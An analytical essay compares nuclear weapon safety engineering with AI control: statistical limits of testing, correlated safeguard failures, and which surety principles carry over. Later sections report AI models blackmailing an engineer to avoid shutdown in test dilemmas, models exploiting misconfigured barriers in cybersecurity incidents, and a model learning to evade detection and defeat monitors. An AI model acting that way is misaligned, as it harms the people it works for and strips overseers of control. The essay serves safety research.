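When Stevens began reading accident reports in 1968, 23 American nuclear weapons had been directly exposed to fire in accidents without a nuclear detonation. That record is compatible with a detonation risk of up to 12 per cent for each weapon in a fire. The limit for accidents is one in a million, more than 100,000 times smaller, so the record could not show that the weapons met it.

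Even the 12 per cent limit is optimistic, because it treats the 23 weapons as 23 separate trials. Five weapons burned together at Bunker Hill and four at Thule. If, for example, the 23 weapons had burned in ten fires, and all the weapons in a fire tended to behave alike, the limit would be closer to 26 per cent. The calculation also assumes that future fires will resemble past ones and involve weapons of similar design. Weaver explains that there were too few accidents for useful statistics, and that the next one could differ from them in too many ways.

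Less serious incidents add little evidence. A study for Sandia found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968. If every one of them counted as a trial, the limit would be 1 in 400, and many of the weapons had only been dropped or bumped.

Showing directly that a failure probability is no higher than one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, though the number depends on the confidence required. Darby points out that the government gives engineers probability limits without saying how confident they must be of meeting them. After 2.5 million trials without a failure, an engineer would meet the one-in-a-million limit at 90 per cent confidence but not at 95.

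### Rare joint failures

Testing two safeguards separately and multiplying their failure rates avoids the millions of trials needed to test them together, but it assumes that they fail independently. If each safeguard passes 3,000 trials, the results contain no information about how the second behaves when the first has failed, because the first never failed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail together could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000.

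Testing both safeguards together is better in principle, but 3,000 joint trials are far too few. In the earlier beta-factor example, 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures had a shared cause, and both failed together about 11 times in a million. At that rate, testers would have only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing a joint failure in 3,000 trials. They would need about 270,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance.

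Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, work through a similar problem for aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. Both were at NASA's Langley Research Center. They imagine three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two programs fail together during an hour is about

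3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1 in 93 million. Without that assumption, the same three programs could have a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. The assumption of independence can therefore change the answer by a factor of about a million, and nothing in the separate test results would reveal the error.

A long test may not reveal dependence between failures either. In another of their examples, each program fails about once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures happen about once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely produce no joint failure. An engineer who took this as evidence of independence would put the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

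Butler and Finelli say of such experiments that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". An experiment can show that unreliable programs fail together, but it cannot show that extremely reliable ones do not. Butler and Finelli also consider it dangerous to measure dependence where failures are common and assume that it stays the same where they are rare. Knight and Leveson's results give a specific reason for concern. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. They suggest, as one explanation, that ordinary testing catches the faults peculiar to one program and leaves the shared misconceptions. If so, the failures that remain after thorough testing would be the most likely to coincide.

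Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent in computers with separate casings and power supplies, though nobody can prove this by testing. They do not make this assumption about design errors, in hardware or software, because such errors come from human reasoning and follow no known physical law.

### Why Sandia relied on physics

Donnell writes that it is "impossible to test-in safety", and gives three reasons. Destroying enough weapons in realistic accidents would cost too much, no facilities exist that can reproduce some of the specified conditions, and accidents vary too much for any number of tests to be adequate. More money could help with the first two problems but could not solve the third, because the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, about 3/n, applies only to accidents like the ones in the tests.

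Testing is much better suited to the "always" half of the requirement. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Sandia takes about 13 weapons from each family, removes the nuclear parts, and puts the weapons through tests that include crashing them into walls, dropping them, submerging them and setting them on fire. Reliability requirements are often around 0.9, and Darby calculates that 22 successes in a row would establish this with 90 per cent confidence. The same 22 successes would provide almost no evidence that a failure probability is as low as one in a million.

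Sandia's engineers based their safety claims on physical properties, such as the melting point of a weaklink's material. A few measurements of these properties can support a conclusion about a wide range of accidents, if the theory connecting the measurements to the accidents is right.

Engineers still use tests in this approach, but for different purposes: to calibrate and check computer models, to study complicated conditions the models cannot represent, and to confirm that sampled parts still behave as expected. Tests can also refute a safety claim, as the burned circuit boards did, much more easily than they can establish one.

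Independence is harder to support with physical arguments than the behaviour of a single part, because it does not correspond to any material property. Engineers therefore have to rely on the kind of reasoned judgement that Brewer recommends. Darby illustrates how much uncertainty can remain with an example in which experts assess the probability that a safety component will stop isolating the weapon in a particular accident. Their evidence shows only that the chance of this probability exceeding 1 in 10,000 is between zero and 20 per cent. Stevens, who had spent much of his career on the problem, wrote that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot ever be really known", in a history obtained by the National Security Archive (2022).

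### Tests of AI safeguards

Anthropic ran a small test of this kind on real AI safeguards when it checked its monitors against its own cybersecurity incidents. Each of the three incidents that the company studied in depth would have been caught by at least one monitor. With only three cases, the probability that all the monitors miss an incident could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic also already knew about these incidents, so they are not a fair sample of what the monitors might face.

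The company's scan of roughly 481 million transcripts is large enough to support a very low limit, but only for incidents the scan can recognise, and an earlier search missed one of the four incidents. If the scan and a live monitor miss the same kinds of incidents, those that get past the monitor will also be missing from the count.

Unlike a weaklink, an AI monitor can be tested millions of times without being destroyed, so testers could in principle carry out the three million trials that are impossible for a bomb. But it is hard to find three million cases that resemble the real threat. Knight and Leveson could generate inputs at random because random radar echoes were a fair approximation of what the program would have to process. A misaligned model, or a person attacking a safeguard, would look for the inputs on which the safeguards fail. A joint failure rate of one in a million gives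 little assurance if an attacker can find the failing case and use it repeatedly.

It is also harder to tell when an AI safeguard has failed. The researchers who tested programs had a reference program with the right answers, but people may disagree about whether a model's action was dangerous. If both the monitor and the human reviewer miss the danger, nobody will record a failure.

Figures such as 0.44 do not apply directly to AI control. They could be too optimistic, because the programs had no reason to deceive anyone, or too pessimistic, because a sandbox and a monitor differ far more than two programs for the same task. Even the results for code and exam questions disagree. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures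 with other models when writing code.

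## Which surety principles carry over to AI control

The case for borrowing from weapon surety can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. No single AI safeguard is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.
2. Several imperfect safeguards can be reliable enough together if they fail independently.
3. Weapons engineers obtained independent safeguards by using different mechanisms that behave predictably.
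4. AI developers can do the same.

If all four premises are true, developers have good reason to build control measures the way Sandia built bomb safety systems. The step from weapons to AI is the weakest premise, but the other three also need some qualification.

### Why one safeguard is not enough

Dung and Mai reject the "unitary model of AI safety", their term for the search for one extremely dependable technique. They argue from the record of existing methods that no known technique guarantees enough safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly says that two common ways of shaping a model together provide reasonable but imperfect control over current systems, if developers apply them carefully. One rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, and the other intervenes directly on the model's internal activity.

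This premise describes only present methods, and a breakthrough could overturn it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is attempting one. It wants to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does, then use the explanation to predict and correct the network's behaviour in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Even someone who chose to lead the project therefore expects it to fall short of those goals, so developers cannot count on a single sufficient safeguard.

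### What several safeguards can add

If safeguards are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. AI safeguards may not remain independent as models improve. *Returning to ARC* predicts that monitoring and control will break down at some point, when people who have only untrustworthy AI advice can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, but *Returning to ARC* suggests that many methods would fail at about the same time. It also describes attempts to influence how models generalise from their training as "very correlated", because very capable models might learn to game their training however developers arrange the details.

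The author guesses that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance of existing alignment and control methods breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. "Breaking down" here means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without its taking over. Suppose that the chance is 25 per cent, and that in all other cases a developer's safeguards fail 1 per cent of the time. The total chance of failure is then

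0.25 + (0.75 × 0.01) ≈ 0.26.

However many safeguards of the existing kinds the developer added, the total could not fall below 0.25.

The estimate is a guess about future systems. The same author does not expect existing systems to take over, and thinks developers could push present methods much further than they have. Two safeguards might therefore be fairly independent for today's models but fail together for later ones. Once weapons engineers judge two stronglinks to be independent, they can rely on that judgement as long as the weapon and its surroundings stay much the same. AI developers would have to repeat the judgement for each more capable model.

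### What weapons engineers achieved

The premise about weapons is overstated. Sandia used different mechanisms with predictable behaviour, but its engineers had almost no data on joint failures, and in some weapons both stronglinks relied on the same weaklink. Donnell concedes that every design has aspects that "can never live up to the perfection implied by" the term "assured safety".

Nuclear weapon engineers made individual parts predictable, then argued, without being able to prove it, that the parts would fail independently. AI developers cannot prove independence either, so in this respect the nuclear standard is easier for them to meet. But they also need predictable safeguards, because an engineer who does not know how two safeguards behave has little basis for arguing that they will fail separately.

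Donnell also lists a requirement to minimise the number of features critical to safety while making sure that none is missing. Engineers could then keep unusually strict control over the materials, manufacture and later design changes of those features. Defence in depth, as AI developers describe it, tends to encourage more layers, whereas Sandia required a minimum of only three safety subsystems and demanded a great deal of each.

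### Whether AI developers can do the same

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, make the most direct case that engineering methods carry over. They start from the standard formula for total risk,

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often a harmful event i happens each year, cᵢ is the harm it does, and the sum covers every such event. The formula is useful only if analysts can list the events and estimate their frequencies. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for systems built on large language models, much as Stevens's department found it impractical for a burning weapon.

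They propose drawing instead on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields that work without probabilities. Examples include fail-safe design, physical separation, layered defences and sacrificial parts that absorb damage. In an earlier trial, reviewers applied the catalogue to an AI system that looked up answers in a knowledge base but sometimes made things up. They judged 15 per cent of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or adopted another 31 per cent.

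This is modest evidence. The percentages reflect what reviewers thought promising, not how much any strategy reduced errors, and the trial did not cover attacks or deliberate harm. The trial suggests that other fields of engineering can give AI developers useful ideas, but it does not show whether those ideas provide comparable protection.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) is more cautious. It treats nuclear power as a good example of defence in depth, but finds that many of the industry's specific measures do not suit AI. Spare parts help in a reactor because it is hardware, but this kind of redundancy is less useful for software. It is also harder to assess how likely an AI safeguard is to fail, because advanced AI systems have many possible designs and ways to fail, while reactors and their accidents follow a limited number of patterns.

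*Superintelligence Strategy* adds that nuclear weapons rested on rigorous physics, while AI research often advances through "atheoretical tinkering". This contrast is fair, and AI's lack of theory is a serious gap now, but weapon safety once had a similar gap. The physics that made bombs explode did not make them safe. The science behind stronglinks and weaklinks came later, partly from heating ordinary materials.

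Some AI safeguards are already more predictable than others. Engineers can inspect the settings that cut a computer off from the internet, but they cannot inspect a model's aims in the same way. Whether developers can do what Sandia did therefore depends on the safeguard and on which of Sandia's principles they want to apply.

### Isolation

At Sandia, isolation means keeping dangerous energy away from the parts that could use it. This principle has a clear published counterpart in restricted access. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) says that to argue isolation makes an AI system safe, a developer would have to show that the system can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels and cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. The paper's example is a system with no outside network connection that can interact only with a few trusted developers.

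These conditions resemble the barrier around a weapon's exclusion region and the limit on what may pass through it. Sandia's engineers can tolerate a small leak of energy because they know roughly how much the parts inside need. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much text an AI system can exchange with a developer before it could mislead or manipulate that person. This may be one reason Clymer and colleagues rate isolation as strong in practicality and maximum strength but weak in scalability, since a more capable system can do more through the same channel.

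A weapon's barrier also has to open only once, for authorised use, while an AI agent uses its channels whenever it works. Even a simple barrier can be set up wrongly, as happened in the misconfigured cybersecurity tests of 2026. Anthropic attributed the incidents involving its models partly to a failure of operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A gap in a bomb's barrier is dangerous only if stray energy happens to reach it, whereas an AI agent may find a gap and use it.

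### Incompatibility

Incompatibility appears to have no published counterpart in AI control. Donnell's definition uses the word "inadvertently", which restricts the principle to accidents. A person who knows a stronglink's pattern and has the means to send it can do so every time, and so could an AI system. Passwords and encryption keys guard against deliberate misuse, but they correspond to use control, not incompatibility.

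### Inoperability

A weaklink relies on a material property, such as a melting point, to disable a weapon permanently before its barrier fails. No published AI safeguard appears to do the same, since software has no such property and an operator can restore a deleted model from a copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce materials. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero add that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can prevent its spread.

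The nearest published idea is Gutfraind and Bier's proposed fail-safe software, which would respond to an anomaly by entering a safe state, such as handing control to a person. Unlike a weaklink, it depends on something detecting the anomaly first, and the operator can later reverse the change.

### Predictability and what training teaches

Sandia calls a part predictable only if its behaviour follows from properties that engineers can test, control and verify. For a trained model, the corresponding question is whether good behaviour learned in one setting generalises to others.

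*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure Anthropic had reported the year before. In fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause in the Claude 4 models was a gap in safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chats, but the dilemmas gave the models tools and let them act on their own. Weapons designers had made a similar mistake about how plastics would behave in a fire.

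The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, which tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rates. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
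| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and tends to explain its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone did little, even though the tests closely resembled the training. Adding reasons helped much more. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes little misalignment and makes what remains harder to detect. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model then hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations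 unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way.

Training the model to give advice worked better. In those examples a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so the training was quite unlike the tests. It still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and produced the best overall score in an audit. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) also helped. In one experiment, the two together cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

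OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results from a related method. Researchers trained models on documents that portrayed AI as either aligned or misaligned. The documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse in situations similar to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after the models were trained to reason. In more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, and it is not clear which difference matters.

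There is also stronger evidence that alignment training can generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But public benchmarks already existed for many of these problems, which is partly why the study could measure success. Assured safety was meant to cover accidents that nobody had thought of, so success against known problems does not meet that standard.

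Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly. He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had successes, which is consistent with Lindsey's report because some training carries over and some does not. Researchers mostly find out which by trying. Kutasov and colleagues describe several of their own results as surprising, so the effects of alignment training are hardly predictable in the way that a weaklink's failure temperature must be.

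Similarly, Lindsey expects that monitors which read a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This kind of monitor may perform differently with each new model, whereas a metal's melting point is the same in every weapon. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

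ARC's research aims for something closer to Sandia's use of physics. *Returning to ARC* explains that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of mathematical problem, but nobody can work out the rate by analysing how the model operates. ARC is betting that good explanations of such behaviour exist, and that finding them is not much harder than training the behaviour. *Returning to ARC* considers the first bet very likely to succeed but gives the second less than an even chance. Predictability therefore carries over to AI as a published research goal, but developers cannot yet rely on it.

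### Accident and adversary

The main objection to borrowing from surety is that a capable AI system might search for weaknesses in its safeguards. Fires and crashes stress a weapon without regard to where its safeguards are weak, so a rare weakness is likely to remain harmless, but a system pursuing a goal can keep trying until it finds that weakness. *Returning to ARC* explains how training could produce such a system. Developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, so a model may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well. It would then have a motive to defeat every safeguard that might expose it, and that motive would be a common cause of failure for all of them.

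Defenders of the comparison can reply that surety covers hostile people as well as accidents. Donnell recounts that a military commission in the late 1950s called for more work on the safety of sealed weapons. Only minor changes followed, most of them to stop deliberate unauthorised use by an adversary or an insider. Weapons designers were therefore working on human threats before they properly understood what a fire could do to a weapon. Google DeepMind assigns an untrusted AI system a role close to that of an insider.

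This reply is correct, but it does not defend the principles to which the objection applies. Surety deals with hostile people through guards, the two-person rule and coded locks, not through unique signals and weaklinks. Donnell thinks that fuller integration of safety and use control would significantly improve surety, which implies that the two are still partly separate even in weapons. Someone who accepts the reply should therefore look to nuclear security and use control for ideas about handling a hostile AI system.

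Klyman and Piliero report that Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Matheny was describing a goal, not an existing device. The comparison is also limited because a misaligned AI system might try to open its own lock, which a bomb does not do.

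Gutfraind and Bier also treat accidents and adversaries separately. Their catalogue has a category of strategies against opponents who adapt, and they recommend considering language models as potential adversaries as the models become more capable. Secrecy and deception can help against an opponent, whereas Sandia usually left the pattern of the unique signal unclassified. Unpredictability can also help. If customs officers can search one lorry in ten and always search the first of each ten, a smuggler can avoid that position. If they choose at random, every load of contraband has a 10 per cent chance of being found.

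Recent incidents do not fit clearly into either category. A model can cause harm while pursuing a narrow task without having harm as its goal, and some of the gaps that models used resulted from ordinary mistakes. Surety offers useful guidance on preventing one mistake from removing every layer of protection, but much less on stopping a persistent agent from searching for the next gap.

### Usefulness and safety

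Fabien Roger, who has worked on AI control, compares the conflict between "always" and "never" in nuclear weapons with the trade-off between usefulness and safety in AI control. He finds the nuclear record somewhat encouraging because the United States was willing to spend billions on security, apply the two-person rule and install codes in hundreds of missile silos, even where this made the arsenal less efficient. He thinks these measures came too slowly and partly in response to incidents, but still accomplished more than current investment in securing AI.

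The trade-off is similar in kind, but it affects daily work with AI much more. Suppose that each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate operations, and that these errors are independent. (The figure is only for illustration.) A weapon that has to work once would then work with probability

0.99³ ≈ 0.97.

An AI agent that needs 100 actions to finish a task would get through without any wrongful block with probability

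0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Independence makes this problem worse. If all three safeguards wrongly blocked the same 1 per cent of actions, the agent would finish without interruption about 37 per cent of the time. Developers therefore want safeguards that miss different dangers but raise false alarms on the same harmless actions, and they may not be able to have both.

Wrongly blocking an action usually does less harm in an AI system than in a weapon, however. An AI agent can often ask a person for approval and continue, whereas there may be no second chance after a warhead fails on its target. The "always" half of the requirement is therefore less strict for most AI systems, though companies feel the effects of wrongful blocks every day. The armed services could tolerate an awkward lock on a weapon they hoped never to use, but a company whose product stops every few minutes has a strong incentive to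 loosen the checks.

Roger also thinks that stronglinks and weaklinks probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions. That is plausible, though the accident record cannot confirm it.

### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Criticism of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons is mostly about treaties and regulation. AI Frontiers argues that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from one another, and that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who found the analogy "informative and incomplete". They noted that governments developed nuclear weapons while private companies lead AI research, and that the dangers of nuclear weapons are better understood than those of AI.

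Klyman and Piliero point out that no particular capability or mode separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, and this criticism also applies to surety. A system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Sandia's safety engineers had to prevent one well-defined event, a nuclear detonation, and could identify the parts and the energy it required. A stronglink can block the firing energy because that energy has no other purpose. AI control has to prevent an open-ended range of harms, and many of the steps towards them also occur in legitimate work.

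Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make almost the opposite complaint, that AI developers borrow too little from the nuclear age. They argue that developers compare the dangers of AI to those of nuclear technology but discard the limits on risk that came with it. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, and he held that society, not technologists, should decide what risk is acceptable. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and safety organisations now make that decision themselves and have weakened terms such as "safety case".

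Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses of AI and consider talk of existential risk speculative, so they might not welcome much of the work on AI control. Their point about limits still applies to it. Developers could object that nobody would be able to verify a limit of one in a million. But Sandia could not verify the Walske criteria by testing, and the criteria were still useful because engineers had to ask whether existing designs met them.

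*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends the analogy after reviewing 43 works that use it. Hatz finds that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for describing strategic problems, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and helps identify policies that are unlikely to work. She considers it informative to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

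The same is true of the weaklink. Knowing that it has no counterpart in AI doesn't make anyone safer, but it should discourage developers from treating a shutdown command as an equivalent. Hatz's defence applies less well to claims about reliability. A policymaker can borrow a concept from nuclear history even if the two technologies differ, but an engineer who multiplies two figures of 1 in 1,000 to get one in a million also needs the kind of evidence that made the nuclear figures believable.
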